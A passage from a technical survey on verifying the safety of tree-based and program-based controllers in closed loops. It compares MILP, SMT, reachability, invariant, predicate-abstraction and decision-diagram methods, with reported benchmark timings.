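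(A commercial solver would avoid all this here. Its preprocessing would notice that 0.5 lies in only one leaf, fix the decision, and compute the run step by step. This shortcut disappears when the start set straddles a threshold at many steps.)

In this example, the number of splits need only grow in proportion to the horizon. In the worst case, both copies remain feasible after every split, and the number of copies approaches the number of leaf histories, $L^T$. Kantchelian and colleagues showed that, unless P = NP, no encoding of tree ensembles avoids this kind of growth in general. They start from a logical formula whose clauses each contain three conditions, and turn each clause into a small tree that returns 1 if the clause is true and a large negative number if it is false. The sum of the trees is positive only for an assignment that satisfies every clause, and deciding whether such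 an assignment exists is NP-complete.

### Measured times for single decisions

Biggs and Perakis compared the encodings on random forests with one to five input variables. The trees averaged 2,893 leaves. They used the Gurobi solver on a laptop with a limit of 30 minutes per problem, and counted unfinished problems as taking the full 30 minutes.

| Trees | One variable per leaf | One variable per test | Big-M |
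|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.47 s | 0.98 s | 1.00 s |
| 8 | 8.5 s | 49 s | 56 s |
| 16 | 103 s | 1,111 s | 628 s |
| 32 | 983 s | 1,552 s | 1,478 s |

With 32 trees, Gurobi failed to finish 32% of the problems with the per-leaf encoding, 76% with the per-test encoding and 66% with big-M, so the true averages in the last row are higher. Each doubling of the number of trees slowed the per-leaf encoding by a growing factor, until the time limit began to distort the figures. On real data about concrete and wine, the per-leaf encoding's advantage shrank as the number of inputs grew, and the per-test encoding was sometimes faster.

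A single tree with about 2,800 leaf variables took half a second. The quadrotor loop over 30 steps has almost as many, but it requires choosing a leaf 30 times instead of once, so a user can't judge how hard a loop will be from the number of 0/1 variables.

Mišić's measurements show that the gap between the relaxed maximum and the true one is more informative. These are the results for three of his forests, each with 500 trees, which he solved exactly:

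| Data | Leaves | Test variables | Gap of the relaxation | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solubility of compounds | 159,639 | 9,646 | 0.0% | 178 s |
| Strength of concrete | 145,262 | 13,988 | 2.2% | 847 s |
| Quality of red wine | 162,936 | 3,981 | 4.5% | 1,160 s |

The wine forest has the fewest 0/1 variables but took the longest to solve. Mišić also tried a weaker encoding that links each leaf to its tests one at a time. With that encoding, the gaps on the wine data were around 12,000%, and the solver finished only 2 of 20 problems within 30 minutes.

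A tighter encoding does not always solve faster, though. Biggs and Perakis strengthened the per-test encoding with inequalities that exploit repeated tests on the same variable. If a leaf requires $x \le 5$ and then $x > 2$, the basic encoding limits the leaf variable by each test separately, so the leaf variable and both test variables can equal one half in the linear relaxation. Limiting the leaf variable to at most the variable for $x \le 5$ minus the variable for $x \le 2$ rules this out. Controllers with few state variables repeat tests often (the quadrotor tree has about 15 per variable), so this inequality should apply to them. It usually made Gurobi faster in Biggs and Perakis's simulated experiments. Another set of inequalities gave a tighter relaxation but made the solver significantly slower, perhaps because each inequality contained many more variables.

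The method can still be too slow for models of moderate size. Kantchelian and colleagues computed exact answers for an ensemble of 1,000 trees of depth 4 that distinguishes handwritten 2s from 6s. They then trained a more robust ensemble of 1,000 trees of depth 6, which has at most 64,000 leaves, and the solver was still running after a day on a six-core machine.

Mišić also reduced the solver's work in a way that a verifier could use. He left out all tests below a chosen depth, which lets the solver pick any leaf beneath the cut. The resulting maximum is never below the true one, so it would still be a valid bound in a safety proof. On the concrete data with 100 trees, the input chosen with only the top 9 levels was essentially optimal for the full trees, which were up to 24 levels deep. But a proof needs the bound, which can remain loose at depths where the chosen input is already close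 to optimal.

### The missing closed-loop measurements

Each of these results concerns a single decision. Mišić assumes a one-time decision and leaves multi-stage decisions to future work. No published study appears to have measured how MILP proofs for a tree-controlled loop scale with the number of leaves and the length of the horizon.

Related work shows that the approach is possible. *Stability Verification of Neural Network Controllers using Mixed-Integer Programming* (2022) proves that if a MILP can represent two functions exactly, it can also represent their composition exactly. Applied repeatedly, this result covers a tree controller with linear dynamics over any number of steps. *Approximate Dynamic Programming for Constrained Piecewise Affine Systems* (2023) uses MILPs to bound the runs of a closed loop over a finite number of steps, for a learned policy and piecewise linear dynamics,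 but the policy is not a distilled tree. *In Search of Trees* (2024) mentions MILP as a way to construct tree policies with guarantees, not to verify existing ones.

Results for ensembles could make loops look either easier or harder to verify than they are. The state changes between decisions in a loop, so contradictory leaf choices are harder to rule out than in an ensemble. But a controller that keeps pulling the state back also limits how far the relaxed runs can spread, as in the example above.

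### Choosing between MILP and SMT

A MILP is better than an SMT encoding for finding the worst-case margin. Each SMT query checks only one limit, so finding the margin to within a thousandth of its possible range takes about ten queries. A MILP solver computes the maximum directly and maintains a proven upper bound throughout the search. If it runs out of time with a bound of 0.45 on a variable whose limit is 0.4, it has still proved that no run exceeds 0.45.

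The relaxation can also replace a lot of case analysis. For the start set [−0.2, 0.1], the earlier SMT argument needed up to 58 conflicts to prove that $x$ stays between −0.5 and 0.5 for 10 steps. The relaxation proves it without splits by solving 20 small linear programs, which find the maximum and minimum of $x$ at each step. It also works for the system $x' = 2x - u$, where all $2^T$ histories occur, because with boxes from −1 to 1 the relaxed next state stays in that range.

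The maximum in that last proof equals the limit exactly, which leaves no room for error. MILP solvers normally use floating point and accept tiny constraint violations, so Kantchelian and colleagues placed their inputs $10^{-4}$ past each threshold. It is safer to require a margin well above the solver's tolerance, or to check the result with an exact solver. SMT solvers such as Z3 use exact fractions for linear arithmetic, so they are preferable when a claim holds with almost no margin.

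SMT is also more convenient when the condition to encode has many alternatives. If the goal is "position at least 0.5", a run that misses it satisfies one linear inequality per step, which can go directly into a MILP. If the goal is a box in six variables, a run that misses it violates at least one of the box's 12 bounds at every step, and encoding which one requires more 0/1 variables.

Nonlinear dynamics are the strongest argument against MILP, because every curve needs a linear substitute. Chang and colleagues enclosed the cosine in mountain-car between a chord and a tangent line, and the same two inequalities work in a MILP. The gap between the lines shrinks with the square of the interval's width, so splitting the interval in half cuts the gap to about a quarter but adds another 0/1 variable per step.

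A quick test is to solve only the linear relaxation for horizons of 1, 2, 3 steps and so on. For the quadrotor-sized encoding, this is a linear program with a few thousand variables. If its maximum stays under the limit, the proof needs no branching. If the maximum exceeds the limit after a few steps, tighter boxes are worth trying first, because they can shrink the relaxation gap without adding 0/1 variables.

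## Shortening the horizon: step-by-step queries, invariants and abstraction

The SMT and MILP encodings put all T steps into one formula, and each added step can multiply the number of leaf histories the solver has to rule out. A verifier can instead solve many short formulas. One way is to enclose the reachable set in a box every few steps and start again from the box. Another is to find a set of states that the loop never leaves, which can be checked with a one-step formula. The verifier can also sort the states into groups and work out which groups lead to which.

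### Starting again from a box

Chang and colleagues call this *recursive reachability analysis*. The verifier unrolls a block of $s$ steps, with $s$ much smaller than $T$, and computes a box that contains every state the loop can be in at the end of the block. That box becomes the start set for the next block.

A box in $n$ variables has $2n$ sides, and finding each side means maximizing or minimizing one variable over all runs of the block. With linear dynamics and a tree of $L$ leaves, this takes at most

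$$\frac{T}{s} \cdot 2n \cdot L^s$$

linear programs for the whole horizon, which grows linearly with $T$ if $s$ is fixed. The block length matters much more. For a three-leaf tree, two state variables and 200 steps, the worst cases are:

| Steps per block | Blocks | Histories per block | Linear programs, at most |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 200 | 3 | 2,400 |
| 2 | 100 | 9 | 3,600 |
| 5 | 40 | 243 | 38,880 |
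| 10 | 20 | 59,049 | 4,723,920 |

A single formula for all 200 steps covers up to $3^{200}$, or about $3 \times 10^{95}$, histories. (If a block has more than one step, the verifier must also check the steps inside it against the unsafe states, because the box describes only the last one.)

This method is less precise than the set-based verifiers described earlier. Those keep every piece of a cut set, so the pieces can multiply, while here the verifier keeps only one box, which also contains the states between the pieces. In the system that pushes its state towards zero by 0.3 per step, the start set [−0.2, 0.1] becomes two pieces, [0.1, 0.3] and (−0.3, −0.2], and the smallest box containing both is [−0.3, 0.3]. The second step gives [−0.3, 0.3] again, although the true states are back in [−0.2, 0.1]. With two-step blocks the verifier finds [−0.2, 0.1] exactly, because the solver follows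 both pieces separately inside the block.

The wrapping effect also returns. The square that turns by 45° per step becomes 16 times as wide after eight one-step blocks, but it does not grow with two-step blocks, because a quarter turn maps the square onto itself.

These errors can compound. Suppose each boxing makes the set 5% wider and nothing in the loop shrinks it. After 200 one-step blocks the set is about 17,000 times too wide, while after 20 ten-step blocks it is only 2.7 times too wide. So it makes sense to use the longest block that the solver can handle quickly. A controller that keeps pulling the state back may cancel the growth, in which case one-step blocks can be good enough.

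### Exact trees for networks, and how much faster they are to check

Chang and colleagues used this method to compare neural networks with trees that choose the same action in every state. Their conversion builds the tree from the root down. At each node it looks for a ReLU unit whose input can be both positive and negative among the states that reach the node, and it splits on the sign of that input, which is a weighted sum of the state variables. Once the sign of every unit is settled, each output of the network is a linear function of the state, and the remaining splits determine which output is largest. The algorithm uses a linear program to check whether any state can reach a branch, and it omits the branch if no state can.

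Their smallest example has one hidden unit, which receives the state variable $x_1$. If $x_1 \le 0$, the unit outputs zero and the network's three outputs are 0.001, 0 and 0, so it picks action 1. If $x_1 > 0$, the third output is $x_1$ instead of 0, so the network picks action 3 when $x_1$ exceeds 0.001. The tree has two tests and three leaves, two of which give action 1.

The proof of their size theorem gives a bound on the number of leaves. For a network with $n$ inputs, $m$ possible actions and hidden layers of widths $w_1, w_2, \dots$, the tree has at most

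$$2^{m-1} \prod_j \sum_{k=0}^{n} \binom{w_j}{k}$$

leaves. If the number of inputs and layers is fixed, this is polynomial in the width, whereas earlier exact conversions could grow exponentially with it. The number of inputs is in the exponent, however. Two hidden layers of 32 units give a bound of about 1.1 million leaves for mountain-car, which has two state variables and three actions, and about 3.4 billion for cart-pole, which has four state variables and two actions. Real trees can be much smaller than this, and the algorithm converted every controller in the study in under 60 seconds. But the cart-pole trees did grow faster with network size than the mountain-car trees, which Chang and colleagues attribute to the number of state variables.

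Their satisfiability modulo convex programming solver combines Z3's SAT solver with Gurobi. They used it both for the single formula over the whole horizon and for the recursive analysis. The single formula timed out beyond 64 steps on mountain-car and beyond 10 on cart-pole, whereas they ran the recursive analysis for 200 steps on mountain-car and 25 on cart-pole.

The speed-ups mentioned earlier (at most 21 times and 2 times over the network) come from these recursive runs. The tree's advantage grew with the number of layers in the network, which makes sense because each hidden layer adds variables to the network's formula that the tree's formula does not need. The much smaller gain on cart-pole may be due to its larger trees, although the study didn't test this.

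It is less clear what the runs proved. The cart-pole claim concerns only the pole's angle at the last step, for runs that start at rest with the cart's position and the pole's angle both between −0.1 and 0. The paper defines the goal as an angle of at least 12°, which must be a slip, since the stated aim is to keep the pole within that limit. It reports running times but not whether the boxes stayed tight enough to prove each claim. König and colleagues have since covered far more steps of cart-pole by propagating many separate sets.

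### A set the loop never leaves

The number of steps drops out of the problem entirely if the verifier has an *inductive invariant*. This is a set $I$ of states with

$$S_0 \subseteq I, \qquad s \in I \;\Rightarrow\; f(s, \pi(s)) \in I, \qquad I \subseteq S_{safe}.$$

Every run starts in $I$, no step leads out of $I$, and every state in $I$ is safe, so the loop is safe for all time. Only the second condition involves the controller, and its formula contains one copy of the controller. If the dynamics are linear and $I$ is a convex set with $m$ flat sides, checking this condition for a tree with $L$ leaves takes at most $m \cdot L$ linear programs. For the quadrotor tree with 89 leaves and a box in six variables, which has 12 sides, that is at most 1,068 linear programs, however long the run.

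When a set-based verifier reaches a fixpoint, the union of all the sets it computed is an inductive invariant. The toy Pong proof used a looser kind of invariant, a set that the ball may leave as long as it returns within 40 steps.

The hard part is usually finding an invariant set. The safe set itself is often not invariant. Suppose the pushing system starts in [0.08, 0.12] and the claim is that $x$ stays between −0.25 and 0.25. This is true because the state alternates between [0.08, 0.12] and [−0.22, −0.18]. But the safe set is not invariant, since a push takes $x = 0$ to 0.3. No single interval works either, because it would have to contain both 0.1 and −0.2, and therefore 0. The union of the two small intervals is invariant.

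A box also fails as an invariant for almost any mechanical system. Suppose $p$ is a position and $v$ its velocity, so $p' = p + \tau v$. At the corner of the box where $p$ is largest and $v$ is positive, the next position lies outside the box. The same happens with the angle and angular velocity of the pole. An invariant for such a system needs slanted sides, which allow less velocity near the edge, or must be a union of many smaller boxes.

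If the check fails, this particular set does not work, but the loop may still be safe. No algorithm can find an invariant for every safe loop, because combining it with simulation would decide the reachability question that Schilling and colleagues proved undecidable.

Some of the search can be automated. *k-induction* keeps the original claim but assumes that it holds for $k$ steps in a row and tries to prove it for the next. With $k = 2$ this proves the claim above. If two states in a row are safe, the first cannot lie between −0.05 and 0.05, because the push would take it beyond 0.25. From all other safe states the two pushes cancel, so the third state equals the first. The verifier must check the first two steps of the run separately. The formula has $k$ copies of the controller, so a large $k$ brings back the growth the method is meant to avoid.

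Another algorithm, IC3, builds the invariant from many small conditions. When a one-step query finds a state from which the loop can leave the current candidate set, IC3 tries to exclude that state and similar ones, then repeats the query.

### Groups of states and the arrows between them

Predicate abstraction also produces an invariant, built from conditions that the verifier already has. A *predicate* is a true-or-false condition on the state, such as $x \le 0$. Two states belong to the same group if they agree on every predicate. The verifier draws an arrow from one group to another if the loop can move from some state in the first to a state in the second in one step, and it checks each possible arrow with a one-step formula. It then follows the arrows from the groups that contain allowed starting states. If they never lead to a group with an unsafe state, the loop is safe for all time,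 because every real run follows the arrows. Together, the visited groups form an inductive invariant.

Suppose that in the pushing system with the limit of 0.25, the predicates only test whether $x$ is positive and whether it is within the limit. The start set lies in the group (0, 0.25]. The push takes the states of this group to values between −0.3 and −0.05, some of which are unsafe, so there is an arrow to an unsafe group. This is a false alarm, because only the states in the group below 0.05 reach unsafe values, and no real run visits them.

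*Refinement* removes the spurious path. The verifier checks whether a real run follows it, finds that none does, and adds predicates that separate the states responsible, here $x \ge 0.05$ and $x \le -0.05$. The group [0.05, 0.25] then leads only to [−0.25, −0.05], which leads only back to [0.05, 0.25], and this completes the proof.

With $m$ predicates there can be up to $2^m$ groups of states, and with $A$ actions there can be up to $A \cdot 4^m$ transitions between them. Ten predicates and five actions allow 5.2 million transitions. Most groups are usually unreachable from the initial states, so the verifier never has to examine them, but each refinement that adds a predicate can double the number of groups. The cost therefore depends on how many predicates the proof needs, and only indirectly on the length of the run.

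Predicate abstraction for learned controllers includes only the transitions that the controller takes. *Neural Network Action Policy Verification via Predicate Abstraction* (Vinzent, Steinmetz and Hoffmann, 2022) introduced this version and applied it to neural networks. *Neural Policy Safety Verification via Predicate Abstraction* (Vinzent, Sharma and Hoffmann, 2023) added the refinement loop. The choice of predicates strongly affects the cost, and *Policy-Specific Abstraction Predicate Selection in Neural Policy Safety Verification* (Vinzent, Wu and colleagues) studies how to fit the predicates to the policy.

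### Tree ensembles with a solver of their own

*Safety Verification of Tree-Ensemble Policies via Predicate Abstraction* (Jain, Cascioli and colleagues, 2024) replaces the network with an ensemble of trees. Each tree gives every action a score, and the policy picks the action with the highest total. To decide whether to include an arrow, the verifier uses Veritas, the tree-ensemble solver from *Versatile Verification of Tree Ensembles*, to check whether the policy picks a certain action anywhere in a group. Veritas searches the group for the input that maximizes the action's score minus the best score among the other actions. If this difference is positive, the policy picks the action at that input.

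Veritas only accepts box-shaped restrictions on its input, but an arrow also involves a linear equation that connects the states before and after the step, and its predicates may combine several variables. Jain and colleagues encode these conditions as extra trees. For integer variables, they list every combination of values that violates the condition and add a tree for each one, which gives the action in question too low a score there to be selected. For the condition $y - x = 3$ with both variables between 0 and 9, 93 of the 100 combinations violate it, so the ensemble gains 93 trees. The number of trees grows exponentially with the number of variables in the condition, but according to Jain and colleagues, the conditions are short in practice.

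Their tasks came mostly from planning and had bounded integer state variables and some randomness in the outcomes of actions. They included the block-stacking task Blocksworld, a truck that delivers packages, and Beluga, a logistics problem from Airbus in which a state is unsafe if all storage racks are full. The policies were random forests or gradient-boosted ensembles that imitated neural networks, with 5 to 30 trees and a maximum depth between 4 and 15. Each proof had a limit of 12 hours and 4 GB of memory.

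Veritas was at least 10 times faster than Z3 and Gurobi on the same questions, except on the smallest Blocksworld tasks, where Gurobi was about as fast. The trees were nearly always faster to verify than the networks they imitated, often by orders of magnitude, and several proofs that took seconds for the trees timed out after 12 hours for the networks. The trees performed about as well as their teachers on most tasks, though Beluga was sometimes hard to learn. The comparison uses one method and one generation of network solver, so it is stronger evidence that trees are easier to verify with predicate abstraction than that they are easier to verify in general.

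Jain and colleagues also ran nuXmv, a general model checker, with several methods including k-induction and IC3. Predicate abstraction with Veritas was ahead on about half of the benchmarks, and the best nuXmv method varied from task to task. When the policy could choose only among actions possible in the current state, some nuXmv methods were faster on some tasks. Explicit predicate abstraction, the nuXmv method closest to their own, ran out of memory on every benchmark.

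One experiment tests how verification time depends on the horizon. A small robot drives towards a wall $K$ steps away, and the verifier checks whether it ever hits the wall. For the policies based on one of the two neural teachers, verification time did not change as $K$ grew, because the reason for safety was the same at every distance. Verification time did grow with $K$ for the other teacher, which was unsafe, and for its gradient-boosted imitation. A method that can prove safety for all time may therefore still take longer when the run is longer.

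### Whole sets at once with decision diagrams

Predicate abstraction decides each arrow with its own query. *Safety Verification of Additive Tree Ensemble Policies via Symbolic Search* (Schubert and Höller, 2026) returns to computing the exact set of reachable states one step at a time, but stores the set in a *binary decision diagram*. This is a graph of yes-or-no tests on the bits of the state variables, in which identical parts appear only once. If the set is regular enough, a diagram of moderate size can describe an enormous number of states, and the verifier can compute the successors of all of them in one operation. Because the set is exact, there are no false alarms.

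The difficult step is to find, for each action, the set of states in which the ensemble picks it. Schubert and Höller first computed these sets for the entire state space before the search. In one version, they went through the trees together, cutting the state space into boxes and stopping early in a box if the leading action could no longer lose. For example, if action 1 leads action 2 by 13 points and the remaining trees can narrow the gap by at most 12, their leaves cannot change the choice. In another version, they turned each tree into a diagram with scores at the end of its paths and added the diagrams up.

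Both versions spent most of their time on this preparation, often orders of magnitude more than on the search. But the search only needs the policy's actions in the states it has just reached. So at each step, the third version restricted every tree's diagram to those states before adding the diagrams. The restricted diagrams are smaller because they can take any value in other states.

They tested 30 ensembles from the integer benchmarks of Jain and colleagues, again with limits of 12 hours and 4 GB, and reran predicate abstraction with Veritas on the same machines. The table gives some of the running times in seconds, and a dash marks a run that exceeded a limit.

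| Task | Trees, maximum depth | Steps | Whole state space first (fastest) | Reached states only | Predicate abstraction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocksworld, 4 blocks | 5, 8 | 166 | 2 | 4 | 4 |
| Blocksworld, 6 blocks | 10, 10 | 80 | 430 | 12 | 2,118 |
| Blocksworld, 6 blocks | 20, 8 | 80 | — | 138 | 3,153 |
| Blocksworld, 8 blocks | 30, 8 | 79 | — | 1,459 | 12,140 |
| Blocksworld, 8 blocks | 30, 15 | 74 | 4,339 | — | — |
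| Transport | 20, 15 | 60 | 3,472 | — | — |
| Beluga, largest | 20, 6 | 17 | — | 4 | 26 |

Restricting the work to the reached states made the new method faster than the old one. With this restriction, decision diagrams solved 27 of the 30 policies and predicate abstraction solved 26, while the best version without it solved 25. On the larger Blocksworld tasks, the new method was between about 2 and 180 times faster.

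It failed to solve two policies that the box-cutting version solved, both forests with a depth limit of 15. This suggests running the two versions side by side. Only one of the 30 policies, a gradient-boosted ensemble for 8 blocks, was too hard for every method. For that policy, the search had still ruled out unsafe runs of up to 28 steps when it stopped.

The number of steps hardly explains these times. The 4-block task took twice as many steps as the 6- and 8-block tasks but finished in seconds. Adding blocks enlarges the state space, and larger tasks often had bigger ensembles too, so it is hard to separate the effect of state space size from that of ensemble size.

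Taken literally, the published algorithm stops when the set reached at one step equals the set reached at the step before. The pushing system that alternates between two intervals would never meet this condition, although its second step adds nothing new. A reimplementation can avoid the problem by comparing each set with the union of all earlier ones.

### Where these methods stop

Decision diagrams need a finite number of states, and Schubert and Höller also require the dynamics to be linear expressions in integers. Cart-pole meets neither condition. Rounding its state to a grid would change the system, so a proof would also have to account for the rounding.

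Predicate abstraction accepts real-valued variables, such as those of the robot near the wall. The most recent results for control tasks are less encouraging, however. In *Safety Debugging of Tree-Ensemble Action Policies in AI Planning* (2026), Cascioli, Jain and colleagues repaired unsafe ensembles before verifying them. They searched for unsafe decisions by simulation, adjusted the leaf values as little as possible to change those decisions, and then gave the verifier up to 12 hours. Most ensembles kept their original size of 20 trees with a maximum depth of 5.

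Predicate abstraction proved three of the 21 policies in their results safe, and an IC3 verifier for tree ensembles, still unpublished at the time, proved three more. Nine reached the time limit. On the three tasks with continuous states (a bouncing ball, an inverted pendulum and a car following another), the verifier ran out of memory, although simulation from 10,000 new starting states no longer found any failure.

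The same study compares two policies of equal size, each with 20 trees of depth 5, on two versions of a driving task in which a truck moves along a line of locations on partly icy roads. The verifier took 2 minutes to prove the repaired policy for the smaller version safe. For the larger version, it ran predicate abstraction for 12 hours and timed out without finding a failure, although the policy was still unsafe from 21% of the tested starting states.

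## Controllers written as programs: branches, loops and memory

When a controller is ordinary code, a verifier has to cover the program's *paths*, the sequences of branches that a state can take through the code. A program's length is a poor predictor of how many paths it has.

### Counting paths

Both of these programs contain three tests:

```
u = 0
if x1 > 0:  u = u + c1
if x2 > 0:  u = u + c2
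if x3 > 0:  u = u + c3
```

```
if x1 > 0:       u = c1
else if x2 > 0:  u = c2
else if x3 > 0:  u = c3
else:            u = 0
```

The upper program always runs all three tests, so it has 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 paths. The lower program stops at the first test that succeeds, so it has 4. With $k$ tests, the counts are $2^k$ and $k+1$. With 20 tests, the upper program has 1,048,576 paths and the lower one has 21, although the programs are about the same length.

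Three rules give the number of paths through any program whose loops have a fixed number of passes. Two blocks in a row have the product of their path counts. An if with an else has the sum of the counts of its two alternatives, and a missing else counts as one path. A loop with $n$ passes has the path count of its body raised to the power $n$. A program with $p$ paths then allows up to $p^T$ histories over $T$ control steps. This bound passes a million at the second step for ten tests in a row, and at the sixth step for a chain of ten else-if tests.

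Library functions can hide branches. An absolute value has two paths, a function that clips a number to a range has three, and the maximum of $n$ numbers has $n$. The line `u = clip(a, -1, 1) + clip(b, -1, 1)` therefore has nine paths.

Many paths may be impossible, however. Suppose 20 tests in a row compare the position with ten constants and the velocity with ten others. The constants cut each variable's range into at most 11 intervals, which divides the state space into at most 11 × 11 = 121 boxes, so at most 121 of the 2^20 (about a million) paths can occur. This bound holds only for tests on the original state, because a test on a computed value can cut the state space at an angle.

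Rewriting a program as a tree can make it exponentially larger. For example, a program might start with u = 1 and flip the sign of u once for every positive state variable. With $k$ variables, it has $k$ tests and two possible actions. An equivalent tree has to test every variable on every path, since changing the sign of an untested variable would change the correct action but not the leaf. The tree therefore has at least $2^k$ leaves, which is 4,096 for 12 variables. Converting a tree to a program doesn't increase its size, because a tree with $L$ leaves is already a program with $L-1$ nested tests and $L$ paths.

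### Following paths or merging them

A verifier can follow every path separately to the end of the program, or it can merge the results after each branch and continue with a single description of the possible states. For ten two-way tests in a row, merging means analyzing 20 branches instead of 1,024 paths.

In set propagation, merging usually loses precision. For example, the system $x' = x + 0.3u$ pushes its state towards zero by 0.3 per step. Suppose its start set is [−0.2, 0.1]. If a verifier merges straight after the branch, it gets a box with $x$ between −0.2 and 0.1 and $u$ between −1 and 1. The box does not keep the link between positive states and the negative push, so the computed next state can be anywhere from −0.5 to 0.4. The computed set keeps growing by 0.3 at each end per step, and after ten steps it extends from −3.2 to 3.1.

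Merging after the dynamics instead, as recursive reachability analysis does with one-step blocks, keeps the set at [−0.3, 0.3]. The verifier still follows all $p$ paths within each control step, but the total is $p \cdot T$ paths instead of $p^T$.

An SMT formula can merge the paths after each branch without losing precision. The encoding introduces a new variable for the merged value, for example $u_1 = u_0 + c_1$ if $x_1 > 0$ and $u_1 = u_0$ otherwise. Compilers do the same in *static single assignment* form. The formula grows in proportion to the length of the program and still describes all $2^k$ paths exactly. But the solver has to rule out those paths, which can be slow if almost every test matters. Following the paths separately takes $2^k$ formulas, each easy to solve if the arithmetic and the dynamics are linear.

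A MILP that merges the two branches after each test needs one 0/1 variable per test at each time step. With ten tests in a row and 30 steps, that is 300 variables, compared with 30,720 if each of the 1,024 paths through the tests has its own variable at each step. The merged encoding usually has a looser linear relaxation, because the relaxation can mix the results of the two branches at every merge.

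### What merging saved on behaviour trees

Behaviour trees are a common way to program robots, and they are closer to programs than to decision trees. The robot evaluates the tree from the root at regular intervals, called *ticks*. Each leaf checks a condition or carries out an action, then returns success, failure or "still running". A *sequence* node runs its children in order until one does not succeed, and a *selector* node runs them in order until one does not fail. A tick can visit many leaves, and each can write to a shared memory that later leaves read.

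*BehaVerify* (Serbinowska, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) gives the clearest measurement of path merging. It translates behaviour trees into input for the model checker nuXmv. The naive translation turns every visit to a node into a separate transition, so the model has to store which node is active and what each leaf last reported. The compact translation, *fastforwarding*, merges a whole tick into one transition. Whenever a leaf may change a variable, the translation defines a new version of that variable from the earlier ones, and if the tick skips the leaf, the new version equals the old one. nuXmv computes these versions from their definitions, so the model stores only the values at the start of the tick and one variable for each free choice made during it. For a small drone controller, two ticks take 15 transitions in the naive translation and 2 in the compact one.

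The experiments compared the translations on binary trees of increasing size, with a limit of 5 minutes per run. They checked one property in CTL, a logic for claims about which futures remain possible, and one in LTL, a logic for claims about every execution.

| Nodes | CTL, compact | CTL, naive | LTL, compact | LTL, naive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 135 | 0.06 s | 4.62 s | 1.31 s | 35.49 s |
| 263 | 0.11 s | 53.03 s | 4.27 s | over 5 min |
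| 519 | 0.24 s | over 5 min | 13.62 s | over 5 min |
| 1,031 | 0.57 s | over 5 min | 45.75 s | over 5 min |
| 2,055 | 2.24 s | over 5 min | 153.65 s | over 5 min |

At 263 nodes, the compact model has about $2^{10}$ possible states, and the naive one has about $2^{227}$, of which only about 74,000 are reachable. Both translations gave the same verdict whenever both finished. Even with the compact translation, the LTL time more than tripled each of the last three times the tree doubled in size.

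The benchmark contains no physical system. Its entire state is a bounded counter and a Boolean variable, and the state space grows with the tree because the counter's range does. Serbinowska and colleagues point out that the number of states depends on the variables and their ranges, not on the number of nodes. All their models have finitely many states, which their tool's standard verification modes require. The times in the table are therefore little guide to verifying a behaviour tree that steers a system with real-valued positions and velocities, where the verifier also has to enclose the reachable set.

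The tool can verify the closed loop when the environment is a small grid. In one example, a drone flies to changing goals on a 10 × 10 grid with 22 obstacles, and a neural network with 1,000 hidden units picks each move. The translation runs the network on all 10,000 combinations of drone and goal positions and stores the answers in a table, so the computation needed for verification depends on the number of input combinations, not on the size of the network. nuXmv proved in under a second that the drone avoids the obstacles. For a network with 99.95% accuracy on its training data, it also found a run in which the drone stops and never reaches its goal.

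### What a plain tree lacks

Programs can also contain loops, stored values and products of variables. These affect the three methods differently:

| Feature | Set propagation | SMT | MILP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loop with $n$ passes and $b$ paths per pass | up to $b^n$ pieces per control step | $n$ copies of the body per step | $n$ copies, with 0/1 variables for the tests in each |
| Stored value | one more dimension in every set | one more variable per step | one more continuous variable per step |
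| Product of two state variables | an enclosure for boxes and zonotopes; Taylor models can represent it | nonlinear arithmetic | linear bounds in place of the product |

A loop inside the controller runs to completion within each control step, so a proof over $T$ steps contains it $T$ times. Verifiers usually unroll such loops, and BehaVerify unrolls every loop. Suppose a loop checks ten distance readings and reduces the speed for each one below a limit. This loop takes three lines of code but has $2^{10} = 1{,}024$ paths per control step. If it instead stops at the first reading below the limit, it has only 11 paths, because it behaves like a chain of else-if tests.

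Unrolling only works if the number of passes has a known maximum. If a loop repeats a calculation until the error is small enough, the verifier first has to prove such a maximum. Without one, it needs a *loop invariant*, a condition that each pass preserves, which plays the same role inside the controller as an inductive invariant does for the closed loop.

### Controllers that remember

The most common controller with memory is the PID controller. Its action is a weighted sum of the current error, the total of past errors (the integral) and the latest change in the error. The total follows $z_{t+1} = z_t + e_t$, where $e_t$ is the error at step $t$. A verifier can treat $z$ as an additional state variable, so that the action depends only on the enlarged state.

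Keeping a running total adds a dimension but no paths. It does not widen the start set either, because the total has a known initial value, usually zero. Later steps can be harder, because a total that drifts rules out a fixpoint, as does a drifting cart position or a counter that goes up at every step. Many controllers keep the integral within a fixed range, which bounds it but adds a clipping function with three paths. In an SMT formula, a total connects decisions that are many steps apart, so the contradictions the solver finds may involve more of the run. In a MILP, the relaxation's errors can add up in the total.

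Verma, Murali and colleagues (2018), in *Programmatically Interpretable Reinforcement Learning*, trained a neural network to drive a simulated racing car and then searched for a short program that imitates it. The program they print for the accelerator uses 2 of the car's 29 sensors:

$$u = 3.97\,(c - r_t) + 0.01 \sum_{i=t-4}^{t} (c - r_i) + 48.79\,(r_{t-1} - r_t),$$

where $r$ is the engine speed. The target $c$ is 0.44 if the car is within 0.001 of the middle of the track and 0.40 otherwise. The sum covers only the last five readings, so the program has no loop of unknown length, but a closed-loop proof would have to store four earlier readings as extra state variables. The two branches differ only in the target, which changes the action by 0.04 × (3.97 + 0.05) = 0.16. Merging them would therefore cost little precision.

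Verma and colleagues proved that if the engine speed changes by less than 0.006 in total over the last six readings, the action changes by less than 0.49 from one step to the next. A hand calculation confirms this, since the last term can change by at most 48.79 × 0.006 = 0.29, the first by 0.02 and a switch of target by 0.16, for a total below 0.48. They also proved fixed bounds on the actions, but the simulator clips these anyway. None of the proofs uses a model of the car, so they do not show that the car stays on the track. They allowed up to five nested ifs and gave no running times with the proofs.

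A controller can also use memory to resume an unfinished task. Serbinowska and colleagues rebuilt a drone controller from another tool as a behaviour tree with more than 30 nodes, some of which remember which child was running. nuXmv took 87 seconds to prove that the drone stays within its height limits. The researchers then restructured the tree to re-evaluate its conditions at every tick and keep what it has to remember in the shared memory. This cut the proof time to 0.48 seconds and the number of reachable states from about 7.5 million to about 95,000. The large binary tree took 2.24 seconds with 2,055 nodes, so ranking these controllers by node count would not rank them by verification time.

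The nodes with memory had also caused a fault. If the battery was low when the drone began a manoeuvre, the tree resumed that manoeuvre on later ticks and skipped the battery checks, so the drone did not land when the charge became critical.

### Products and curved tests

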